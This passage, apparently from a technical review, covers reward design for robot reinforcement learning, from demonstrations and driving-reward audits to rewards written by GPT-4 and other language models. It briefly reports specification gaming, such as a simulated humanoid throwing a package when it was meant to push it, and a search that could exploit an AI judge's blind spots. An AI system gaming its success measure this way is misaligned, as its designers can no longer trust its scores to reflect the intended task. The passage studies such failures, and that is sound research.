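Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 3,000 more steps, so V is −3,000. One second (50 steps) later, it predicts 2,900. The advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because the robot made two seconds' worth of progress in one. If a sleeve slips instead and the prediction rises to 3,200, the advantage is −250.

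The software then labels each action "Advantage: positive" if its advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The model learns to reproduce each action given its label. When the robot is working, the software supplies the positive label, so the model produces the kind of action that went better than expected. The threshold usually gave the positive label to about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts. Human corrections always received it, on the assumption that the expert had acted well.

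Amin and colleagues tested the model on laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes. The time limits ranged from 200 seconds for folding a T-shirt or making a double espresso to 600 seconds for assembling, labelling and stacking a box in a factory. After practising, the model had more than twice as many successes per hour as before on espresso and a varied set of laundry, and its failure rate roughly halved. Its final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt. In one run, the robot made espresso for 13 hours.

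Two experiments used no corrections. In the first, four robots practised folding T-shirts and shorts for two rounds of 300 attempts. Their success rate was already high after the demonstrations, and practice mainly made them faster, raising successes per hour by 50%. In the second, the researchers laid out the shirt so that the model often folded it with the collar facing down, and they counted only collar-up folds as successes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the model succeeded 97% of the time. The reward had no term for the collar, because the person judging the result could apply a stricter standard.

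### How far demonstrations go alone

Much of that model's skill came from demonstrations, so the value of further practice depends on how far demonstrations go without it. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, measured this on an arm that costs a few hundred dollars. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball into a basket and ignore two red ones. Cowling trained four kinds of policy on the same recordings:

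- ACT, which learns from scratch and predicts a sequence of movements at a time
- Diffusion Policy, which also learns from scratch and produces movements by gradually removing noise
- SmolVLA, a small pretrained model
- π0.5, a large pretrained model from Physical Intelligence

| Demonstrations | ACT | π0.5 | SmolVLA | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
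| 25 | 11 of 40 | 28 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 6 of 20 |
| 50 | 18 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 25 of 50 |
| 100 | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 6 of 30 |
| 200 | 35 of 40 | 29 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 12 of 30 |

Pretraining gave π0.5 a large lead with 12 or 25 demonstrations, but no measurable lead with 100 or more. With 12 demonstrations, ACT usually closed its gripper beside the ball. With 25 or 50, it often reached the ball and then lost it. With 100, both faults almost disappeared. π0.5's remaining failures were mostly in grasping.

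The other two policies often failed to move. The recordings began with a pause of about three seconds before the operator moved, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to stay still. When trained on the original recordings, it failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. After Cowling cut the pauses, it failed to start in 15 of 150 attempts, which are the ones shown in the table. SmolVLA, trained on the uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200.

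The choice of which weights to train mattered even more for π0.5. Training all the weights in the part of the model that produces movements led to 130 successes in 200 attempts, while training only a small set of added weights, a common way to save memory, led to 4 in 110.

The study covers one task, one arm and one operator. Every version of a policy trained for the same number of steps, so a model with 200 demonstrations trained on each recorded moment about one-seventeenth as often as one with 12. The levelling off at 100 and 200 demonstrations may therefore reflect too little training.

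Still, 100 demonstrations of 17 seconds take only 28 minutes to record, not counting resets. For a simple task like this, that may be less work than setting up reinforcement learning. But more demonstrations don't always help. When Luo and colleagues increased the number for the flipping task from 20 to 200, behaviour cloning's success rate went from 47% to 46%.

### A progress reward learned from successes

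Once a robot has succeeded a few times and failed many times, its own attempts contain information about progress. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a network to tell steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. If f is its estimated probability that a step came from a success, the reward is

r = r_success + λ·clip(log(f/(1 − f)))

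Here r_success is the usual sparse reward, λ is a weight, and clip keeps the second term between −β and β. The second term is zero for a step that looks equally typical of successful and failed attempts. The logarithm is 1.4 when f is 0.8 and −1.4 when f is 0.2. A success classifier recognizes only the finished task, but this network can also reward the gripper for approaching the right object. It keeps learning as new successes and failures arrive.

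Tsao and colleagues prove that this shaping, though not potential-based, also preserves the best policy under certain conditions. The environment must be deterministic, and the software must count how often each step occurred in successes and failures instead of estimating this with a network. A step that never occurred in a success then earns the minimum, −λβ. If a failed attempt shares any steps with successful ones, the robot could have continued from the last shared step by repeating the rest of a success that contains it, earning at least as much at every step and 1 more for finishing. If the attempt shares no steps with a success, it earns the minimum throughout, and any successful attempt earns more. Failing is therefore never the best policy where success is possible. The result is consistent with the theorem of Ng and colleagues, which concerns shaping rewards fixed in advance, because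 the shaping reward here comes from attempts in the same environment.

On a real arm, the method raised the success rate above 80% for picking up an object, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With only the sparse reward, success on the first two tasks did not improve. In simulation, π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, needed about half as many steps to reach 90% success with the method. The penalty for resembling failures also helped, since learning slowed when the researchers mixed successful examples in with the failed ones.

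### Practising only the steps that fail

On a task with several stages, a robot with a sparse reward practises the last stage least, because it has to complete the others first.

Su and colleagues' method, PARTS, leaves a trained π0.5 policy unchanged and adds a small network for each stage where the policy often fails. Each network adds a limited correction to some of the policy's commands and receives a reward when its stage succeeds. Code written by AI coding agents determines when to switch the correction on and whether the stage has succeeded.

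When sorting Lego, for example, the policy often failed to close the gripper far enough because its demonstrations had used larger bricks. Seventeen minutes of practice correcting only the gripper raised the share of bricks sorted in time from 54% to 82%. In a task that involved moving a cable from one router to another, 29 minutes of practice on the insertion raised the rate of full success from 50% to 95%.

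Su and colleagues also report that full-task success rose from 32% to 61% on their two-armed robot. These figures appear to be averages of the share of Lego bricks sorted and the earbud success rate. If so, earbud success rose from 10% to 40%, which fits their statement that it quadrupled. Each result comes from 20 test attempts.

Three other methods did worse with the same amount of robot time. One of them, EXPO-FT, ended up performing worse than the policy it started from. EXPO-FT normally uses human corrections, which the comparison did not allow.

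### Operator time, resets and skill

The 17 and 29 minutes that Su and colleagues report exclude resets and pauses for computing, which can take as long as the practice. In HIL-SERL's memory card task, the robot moved for 53 minutes (32,000 steps) of the 1.5 hours of training. In the timing belt task, it moved for three hours out of six. The rest of the time went on resets, planned stops and computing, and an operator had to be ready to take over. In five of the eleven task set-ups that Luo and colleagues describe, a person put everything back by hand after each attempt.

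RECAP needed more robot time. Box assembly took two rounds of 960 attempts each, 360 of them with corrections. If every attempt lasted the full ten minutes, that would be 320 hours. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on people for success labels, corrections and resets.

PARTS needs no corrections during practice, and it labels successes automatically for the Lego and cable tasks. People still have to find the failing stages and define success for each one. They also have to pull a seated earbud out of its case, because the robot can't. Tsao and colleagues' method doesn't require anyone to design a progress reward, but a person still signalled each success on the real robot arm.

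An operator can correct a robot only when they can react in time and do better than it. Luo and colleagues trained an arm to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Nobody could usefully correct the arm during the stroke, so the researchers provided 30 demonstrations and a person scored each attempt. After 1.25 hours of training, the arm succeeded in all 100 trials, compared with 8% for a policy cloned from 50 demonstrations. Amin and colleagues also left out corrections when training a robot to fold T-shirts, because it was folding almost as fast as the expert, who found it hard to step in.

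## Audits of driving rewards and of experts at work

In the cases so far, the people who wrote a reward usually judged the result too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, checked other researchers' rewards instead. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them in detail, writing to the authors to fill the gaps. They asked eight questions:

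| Question | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving, not just for outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers, arguably in 15 |
| Does it rank outcomes as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Does driving pay at a crash rate people wouldn't accept? | Yes for all 9 |
| Have policies learned to exploit a loophole? | One mild case, a racing car that always kept to the middle of the track |
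| Does it leave out something people care about? | Examples, but no count |
| Does it count the same outcome twice? | Examples, but no count |
| Did the designers tune it by watching the agent learn? | Yes for all 8 papers whose authors described the process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | Yes in 9 of 10 |

The 13 papers rewarded habits such as staying in the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a car may need to change lanes to keep away from a pedestrian. Of the 13 papers, eight were examined in detail, and none of these separated its shaping terms from the reward for the task itself or offered a guarantee like that of potential-based shaping.

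### A crash, a safe trip and a parked car

Knox and colleagues checked how a reward ranks outcomes by estimating its return for three trips: one where the car reaches its destination, one where it drives well until it crashes halfway, and one where it stays parked. They assumed that everyone would rather leave a car parked than have it crash. They ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training.

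The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, was

r = Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

where Δ means the change since the last step, d is progress in metres, v is speed in kilometres per hour, c is collision damage, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the other lane. Suppose the car crashes halfway along a one-kilometre route at 60 kilometres per hour. It has earned 500 for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total damage, which leaves 501. A parked car earns 0 and a successful trip 1,003.

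A safe trip still earns twice as much as a crash, so crashing is not the best policy here. The ranking matters when a safe trip is unlikely, such as in thick fog, when a sensible driver would stay at home.

Two of the nine rewards did rank a crash below staying parked. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same. One reward was for crossing an intersection, a distance of about 20 metres. It paid 1 for getting across, −10 for a crash and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing returned 0.8, a crash −10.1, and standing still until time ran out −1. If p is the share of successful crossings, the two choices are equal when

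−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

which gives p = 0.835. Driving therefore earns more than staying put unless the car crashes on more than about one crossing in six, or once every 110 metres. For the other reward, the break-even point was about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

By the same equation, a realistic level of safety, with the break-even point at one crash in a million crossings, would require a penalty of about 1.8 million instead of 10.

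With a penalty that large, the car might learn only to stay parked, much as walking robots with heavy penalties learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the crash penalty to its proper value during training, as in Hwangbo and colleagues' penalty curriculum. The designer still has to know the proper value, and none of the nine rewards set the crash penalty to it.

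Setting that value requires comparing crashes with travel time, fuel and comfort. Knox and colleagues propose expressing every term in money, since governments already do this for some outcomes. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. Knox and colleagues did not build such a reward, and they found that even simple terms can go wrong. If the reward is the share of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway gets the same average as one that completes half its trips and never starts the others, even though the researchers would much prefer the second car as commuters.

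### Thirty experts and a grid world

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues studied how people design reward functions. Of the 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people, mostly graduate students with reinforcement learning experience, design a reward function in a one-hour session.

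The task was a 200-step version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water grid, and fitness was again measured as the number of steps without hunger. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. All the available algorithms could learn from a reward for not being hungry, but 97% of participants added shaping.

Just over half of the experts (53%) submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards were correct, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners.

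Under one participant's reward, the best policy depends on how far the food is from the water. The agent gets 1 when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only one of the two, and −0.05 when it is both. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it is always hungry but rarely thirsty, and it averages about 0.45 a step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth averages about 0.67 a step by a rough calculation. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often gets thirsty before it arrives and has to turn back, so the average falls to about 0.41 and the best policy is to stay at the water and never eat.

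Most participants (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each state was in itself. One chose "some arbitrary small value" for being thirsty but not hungry. Only 30% mentioned that the agent would add up its rewards over time, which makes an endless supply of half-points attractive. Booth and colleagues consider this way of choosing numbers the main cause of the faulty rewards.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

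Booth and colleagues also looked for *overfitting*, in which a reward works well with the algorithm and settings used to tune it, but another reward works better with different ones. They retrained agents with every reward a participant had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. In 15 of 22 cases (68%), an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 in favour of one that scored 1,031.

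The 68% includes much milder cases. The threshold was a difference of 20,000 over 5,000 training episodes, or an average of four steps per 200-step episode, and a case counted if it met the threshold with any one of the three algorithms.

Larger experiments without participants gave similar results. The researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent did while learning from them, then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between two rankings, which would be 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders, was between 0.04 and 0.12. In a comparison of four algorithms on 107 rewards, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since each score was an average of only ten runs.

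Chance exaggerated the most striking example. One reward scored 232,055 with an algorithm called DDQN and 107 with another, A2C. When Booth and colleagues repeated the comparison 30 times, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, a smaller but still large difference.

These results come from grids of 16 or 36 squares, so the percentages don't carry over to robots. A robot engineer has weeks instead of an hour and can watch the machine move. Shaping was unnecessary on the grid, but without it the brick-stacking arm learned nothing from its usual starting position. Rewards are also harder to check on robots. Booth and colleagues could compute the best policy for each reward and see that it was wrong, but nobody can do that for a humanoid with a dozen reward terms.

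The evidence from humanoids is mixed. One walking reward transferred badly to a second algorithm, but a shorter one from Seo and colleagues worked with three algorithms.

### Why repeated patching overfits

An engineer who revises a reward usually tests each version in the same simulator, with the same algorithm and one or two random seeds (the numbers that determine the chance events in a training run). Suppose ten versions are equally good. Each produces policies that succeed 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between training runs. If the engineer trains each version once and keeps the best, its success rate will be about 75%. If the engineer trains that version again, its success rate will probably fall back to about 60%.

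More seeds would solve that problem, but the weights may still be wrong for situations that never came up in the test environment, because each patch responds to a failure that happened to occur there. A strong penalty on lifting the feet does no harm on flat ground but makes a robot trip on stairs. The patches also depend on the algorithm. If it explores poorly, the engineer may raise the reward for approaching an object until the robot learns to reach it, and that reward may be far too high for a better algorithm. Knox and colleagues add that any later comparison of algorithms will favour the one used to tune the reward.

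Knox and colleagues partly agree that testing and revising rewards is normal engineering. They found no blatant loopholes in the driving rewards, and suggest that trial and error had already removed any. They accept trial and error for tuning shaping terms, if the designer keeps these separate from the reward for the task. They also accept revising the task's reward when designers learn from a robot's behaviour that they had misunderstood what they wanted. They object to changing the definition of the task so that one algorithm does better at it.

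Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn. The engineer can then tune the second version freely and use the first to measure fitness. Singh and colleagues' definition of the best reward supports this, since it makes the best reward depend on the learner. But the engineer still has to measure fitness in environments that weren't used for tuning.

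### Treating the written reward as evidence

Other researchers accept that written rewards will be wrong and try to limit the damage. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, much as inverse reinforcement learning treats a demonstration. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments used for testing. By Bayes' rule,

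P(intended | written) ∝ P(written | intended) × P(intended)

The second-to-last factor is high if, in the test environments, the written reward produces behaviour that the intended reward would also score highly. The last factor is how plausible an intention was beforehand.

Suppose a designer tests a delivery robot on maps with only dirt and grass, and writes a reward that penalizes grass. The reward for lava is zero because the designer never thought of lava. The table lists three intentions the designer might have had, with made-up probabilities.

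| Possible intention | Probability beforehand | Chance of writing this reward | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid grass; lava is harmless | 1/3 | 0.45 | 45% |
| Avoid grass; lava is deadly | 1/3 | 0.45 | 45% |
| Prefer grass; lava is harmless | 1/3 | 0.10 | 10% |

The written reward sends the robot round the grass, which makes the third intention unlikely. It gives no evidence for choosing between the first two, because they lead to the same behaviour on every map without lava. Suppose that crossing lava gains the robot 5 points if the lava is harmless and loses it 100 if it isn't. The average gain from crossing is 0.55 × 5 − 0.45 × 100, or about −42, so the robot should go round, although one that took the written reward literally would drive straight across.

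Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps and made the robot even more cautious by having it plan for the worst of the plausible rewards. It entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did worse when a classifier had first sorted the terrain into the familiar types. In another test, the readings of two sensors, which had always matched, began to differ, and the robot went to a target that both sensors detected.

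This caution makes the robot avoid anything new, including things the designer would have liked. The method also assumes that the intended reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve many planning problems to work out which rewards the designer might plausibly have intended.

### Choosing environments for the designer

The same reasoning can combine several rewards. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked people to write a separate reward for each environment, so that fixing the robot's behavior in one would not break it in another. Software then looked for intentions that would explain all the rewards. For example, the reward for a room with a vase but no person shows how the designer weighs the vase against the table, and one for a room with a person but no vase shows how they weigh the person against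 the table.

They tested the method with 30 people on a grid and 60 people on a simulated seven-jointed arm, which had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. With the method, people took 51.4% less time on average than when they wrote one reward for all the environments. In new environments, the loss compared with the best possible behaviour was also 69.8% smaller.

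The participants were online workers who adjusted sliders until the robot followed a path they could see on the screen. An engineer usually has no such path, only a general idea of what the robot should do. The advantage was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features, and largely disappeared when every environment contained all five. With three, seven or nine environments instead of five, the difference in time was not statistically significant.

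*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) automates the choice of environments. After each revision, the software estimates which intentions remain plausible, then picks the environment where the designer's next reward should rule out the most of them. Those intentions call for different behavior in that environment, so the current reward is likely to fail there.

Fourteen robotics experts used the method to design rewards for a simplified car that had to merge into another lane. Their final rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, than rewards designed with environments that the software chose at random or for being the most crowded. Some of the most useful environments looked easy. In others, the car narrowly missed another vehicle, which the experts clearly didn't want but which broke none of the researchers' seven scoring rules.

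The method suits robots that plan with a known model better than those that learn by trial and error. Checking 100 possible rewards in 100 environments means solving 10,000 planning problems. He and Dragan could solve these in large batches on their simple driving task, but they acknowledge that running reinforcement learning for each would be impractical.

### Scoring a reward before training

Training a policy is a slow way to find out that a reward is wrong. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose checking it against a person's ranking of recorded attempts. If there are no ties, their *trajectory alignment coefficient* is

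(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs

The score is 1 if the reward and people rank every pair of options the same way, and −1 if they disagree on every pair. Suppose a driving reward gives a safe trip 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. These four options form six pairs, and the rankings agree on the other five, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score counts only the order, so a disagreement about a crash counts the same as one about a slightly jerky turn.

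Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score under standard conditions if the attempts in each pair have the same starting conditions. In a study on the hungry-thirsty grid, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. They also took about half as long on average with the score, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the times didn't include the work of ranking the attempts.

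Writing a reward is harder than choosing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained with the resulting rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designers had seen the score and 20% when they hadn't. One group had only six people and the other five, so the size of this difference is very uncertain. The score reduced the work only slightly, as people adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

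The researchers therefore also used a smooth version of the formula to train a neural network to produce a high-scoring reward. On three simulated control tasks, this method did as well as or better than the usual way of learning a reward from people's comparisons. In the racing game *Gran Turismo 7*, it captured different driving styles more distinctly.

A high score applies only to the kinds of behaviour in the recordings, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied recordings. They collected theirs from partly trained agents with different rewards. A policy in training can still learn behaviour that nobody has recorded. The faulty stacking reward, for example, could have scored a perfect 1 if no recording had shown an arm flipping a brick upside down.

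## Language models that write and revise rewards

A reward function is a short piece of code, so a language model can write one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, used GPT-4 for this and automated the rest of the reward design loop around it:

1. The software gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The code shows which quantities a formula can use, such as joint angles and fingertip positions.
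2. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate rewards. Some contain errors, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each working candidate.
4. The software measures each policy's fitness and keeps the reward that led to the best one.
5. GPT-4 receives this reward, along with a record of how the fitness and each reward term changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

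Each search lasted five rounds and tried 80 candidates, and the researchers ran five searches per task.

GPT-4 gets the values of each reward term because a fitness score alone doesn't show which term is causing the problem. If one term stays flat throughout training, the policy hasn't learned to increase it, and GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues supplied only the fitness score, the average normalized score on one group of nine tasks fell by 28.6%.

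They print one revised reward, for a hand that turns an object to a target orientation. The first version added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip, so the hand earned more by keeping its fingers away. GPT-4 replaced this with a term that is highest at contact. It also made the rotation term steeper and added a penalty on fast spinning:

penalty = exp(−5·(ω − 0.5)) if ω is above 0.5, otherwise 0

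Here ω is the object's rotation speed in radians per second. The penalty is almost 1 just above the threshold but less than 0.01 at 1.5 radians per second, so it shrinks as the object spins faster, the opposite of what its name suggests. The software scores a reward only by the fitness it leads to, so a mistake like this can go uncorrected if the policy does well anyway.

### Results against expert rewards

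The researchers compared Eureka's rewards with rewards written by experts for 29 simulated tasks, covering ten kinds of robot. They report that Eureka did better on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalized improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to include ties, because in their detailed results they say Eureka matched or exceeded the experts on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another, which adds up to 24 of 29, or 83%.

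The nine tasks have scores in different units, so the researchers normalized them:

normalized score = (Eureka − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

"Sparse" is the score after training on the fitness measure itself. If the sparse score is 2, the expert reward leads to a score of 10 and Eureka's reward leads to 14, the normalized score is (14 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 1.5.

Eureka was at a disadvantage because the training settings came from the benchmarks, whose designers had tuned them for the expert rewards. But Eureka could use up to 400 training runs per task to raise the score used in the comparison. On a selection of tasks, starting the search from an expert's reward worked better than either the expert's reward or Eureka alone. Ma and colleagues suggest that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a formula.

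Eureka's best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. Eureka wrote a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and the researchers used it to train a policy. They then trained this policy further, with the same reward, on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The hand learned to spin the pen many times in a row, but it never completed a spin when either stage was left out. The researchers, not GPT-4, devised the two-stage plan.

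### Onto real robots

Searching for high scores in simulation can favour movements that overload a real robot's motors. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried a Eureka policy on a real four-legged robot, and the robot failed to walk. They then added an instruction asking GPT-4 for rewards that produce safe, smooth and stable movement.

They also used GPT-4 to set the domain randomisation. The software changed one physical property at a time in simulation, such as friction, and recorded the range in which the policy still worked. GPT-4 then chose which properties to randomise, and by how much, within those ranges. The table shows results on a five-metre track, with a target speed of 2 metres per second.

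| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | None | 0 | 0 |
| With safety instruction | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| With safety instruction | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 versions | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| With safety instruction | GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 versions | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| Written by experts | Chosen by experts | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows suggest that the safety instruction got the robot walking. The best-of-16 figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had to try all 16 versions on the robot to find the best one. The comparison with the experts' policy is also uneven, because that policy was trained for a range of speeds, not just this one. When GPT-4 had to choose ranges without the simulation tests, 15 of 16 policies made the robot move jerkily and dangerously, and many triggered the motors' safety cut-off.

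The robot also learned to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no ready-made reward. It stayed on for 15 seconds on average in the laboratory while tethered to a person, although the simulator couldn't model how the ball deforms. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it stayed on for more than four minutes.

Field, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Touch*, applied Eureka's method to a four-fingered robot hand with touch sensors. The hand had to rotate an object without resting it on the palm. With Eureka's original prompts, none of the five language models they tried produced a reward that worked. The simulator had more than 70 variables, and the models often mixed up their types, so the researchers gave them a list of every name and type. Eureka adds a fixed bonus for success, which can be far too large or too small relative to the other reward terms, so the researchers let the models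 scale this bonus, along with a penalty for failing early.

With both changes, every model wrote at least one reward that beat the expert's in simulation, although many candidates still failed. The best rewards used 5 to 12 variables and 24 to 43 lines of code, compared with 66 variables and 111 lines in the expert's.

In simulation, the new policies rotated objects faster than the expert's policy but lost them sooner. The researchers then trained other policies to copy the new ones using only touch and joint sensors, and tested three of these on the real hand. On average, all three rotated objects further than the expert's policy and held them longer. The best averaged 1.37 full rotations per attempt, 38% more than the expert's 0.99, and lasted 25% longer. Field and colleagues think the faster policies had learned to react to small changes in contact, which helped more on the real hand because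 its touch signals are smoother than simulated ones.

### A judge that watches the robot

Eureka gives GPT-4 numerical feedback but no images or video of the robot. In one test, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. Under Eureka's policy, the humanoid threw the package to the target instead, which counted as a success.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the success score with the judgment of a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. The model splits the instruction into subtasks, such as "place both hands on the rear face of the box". After each policy is trained, the model uses videos of the robot to score each subtask from 0 to 1 and explain what went wrong. The software keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the model revises the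 subtasks and the code.

In one round, the humanoid pushed the package with its torso. The model gave the subtask for the hands 0.5 and changed the reward for pushing to

r_push = (reward for forward motion) × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand is off the box, the product is zero. With a sum, the robot could have made up for the missing contact by pushing faster.

The robot succeeded at this task every time from an early round onward. Its alignment score, which measures how well its behaviour matches the instruction, kept rising, from 0.30 to 0.68. Eureka's alignment score reached 0.28. The table gives averages for all the tasks.

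| Tasks | Measure | Expert reward | Eureka | Reward Design Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with an arm at a table | Alignment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| | Success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 4 with a humanoid | Alignment | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| | Success | 0.08 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.42 |

Watching the robot helped most on the humanoid tasks, where the robot can succeed in more unintended ways. However, GPT-4.1, not people, assigned the alignment scores, and the judge during the search was GPT-5, from the same company. If both models miss the same flaws, the search could exploit them without lowering the final score.

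Like Eureka, this method needs a new training run for every candidate. Lee and colleagues found that it worked much better with eight candidates per round than with one, so the better results take eight training runs per round.

### Trying a reward without retraining

Xu, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *InterEvolve*, avoid these training runs by using one humanoid controller for every reward. They trained it beforehand, partly on recordings of people handling objects. The controller takes a vector z as an extra input, and different vectors produce different behaviours. A second network, B, assigns a vector to each state. To turn a new reward r into a behaviour, the software computes roughly

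z = average of r(s)·B(s) over a stored collection of states

with extra weight on the states that earn the most. If r is high when a foot strikes a box, for example, the resulting z makes the controller seek out such states. It can act on a new reward immediately.

Xu and colleagues tested a method in which a language model writes the reward as a series of stages, each with a condition for moving to the next. A numerical optimizer then tunes the weights and thresholds. A fixed set of checks, which the language model can't edit, determines whether the robot has succeeded. The tests covered eight kinds of task, such as tipping a box onto another face or pushing it around an obstacle.

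| Reward | Success as written | Success after tuning the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Language model's first attempt | 32.2% | 34.6% |
| After rounds of revision | – | 86.5% |

Tuning the numbers in a fixed reward gained at most ten percentage points. Most of the improvement came from changing what the robot was rewarded for and how the reward divided the task into stages. When the researchers allowed only one stage, success fell to 44.7%. But the person's reward was never revised, so the comparison doesn't show that the model revises rewards better than an engineer would.

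The researchers also ran two of the evolved rewards on a real Unitree G1, which kicked and pushed a box using its own camera.

### Six methods under the same conditions

These papers used different tasks, language models and amounts of training, so their results can't show which method is best. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, rebuilt 14 methods in a single program called BIRD and compared six of them on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five methods trained 40 policies per search, eight in each of five rounds, and the sixth trained four.

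In one round of Eureka, all eight candidate rewards for making a robot arm press a button passed the checks for coding errors. After equal amounts of training, however, the policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. Each reward was used to train only one policy, so luck may explain part of the range. Still, an engineer who tried only the worst reward could have spent days looking for the fault.

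REvolve, a method that keeps a varied population of rewards, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. The Reward Design Agent did best on the fourth, humanoid walking and crawling. The other methods were hard to tell apart.

Later rounds improved the policies less than earlier ones. The researchers think this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's hand-written reference reward. On their scale, 0 means two rewards have the same best policies, and unrelated rewards score about 0.7. On ten arm tasks, Eureka's rewards stayed at about 0.2 through all five rounds. Being closer to the reference reward didn't predict better performance, which fits the distinction between reward and fitness.

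InterEvolve also gained most from its first revision, which raised success from 32% to 75%. But its later rounds could still add or reorder stages, while its optimizer set the weights.

### Thirty design choices

The BIRD researchers then tested 30 design choices by adding them to existing methods. Four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the final version
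- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- using task success as the measure of fitness
- including the last four turns of the conversation when asking for a new reward

If all 30 choices had been useless, about one would probably have looked helpful by chance, so one of these four may be a false positive. The other 26 had no clear benefit, including two that are central to Eureka, showing the model the simulator's source code and giving it feedback on each reward term. Ma and colleagues had found feedback on each term valuable with GPT-4. Newer models may need it less, but the BIRD researchers used only one model to write rewards, so they couldn't test this.

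The researchers also started from the Reward Design Agent and tried 24 combinations of choices on four tasks. The best combination and a variant that ranked candidates by the benchmark's own measure took the top two places across all 21 tasks. Both kept their places when the researchers excluded the tasks used during development.

### What people saw in the videos

Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of trained policies. They judged whether the robot completed the task and whether it did so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They didn't know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

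For arm tasks such as pressing a button, the completion ratings closely followed the benchmark scores, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 for robots assisting a patient and 0.26 for humanoids.

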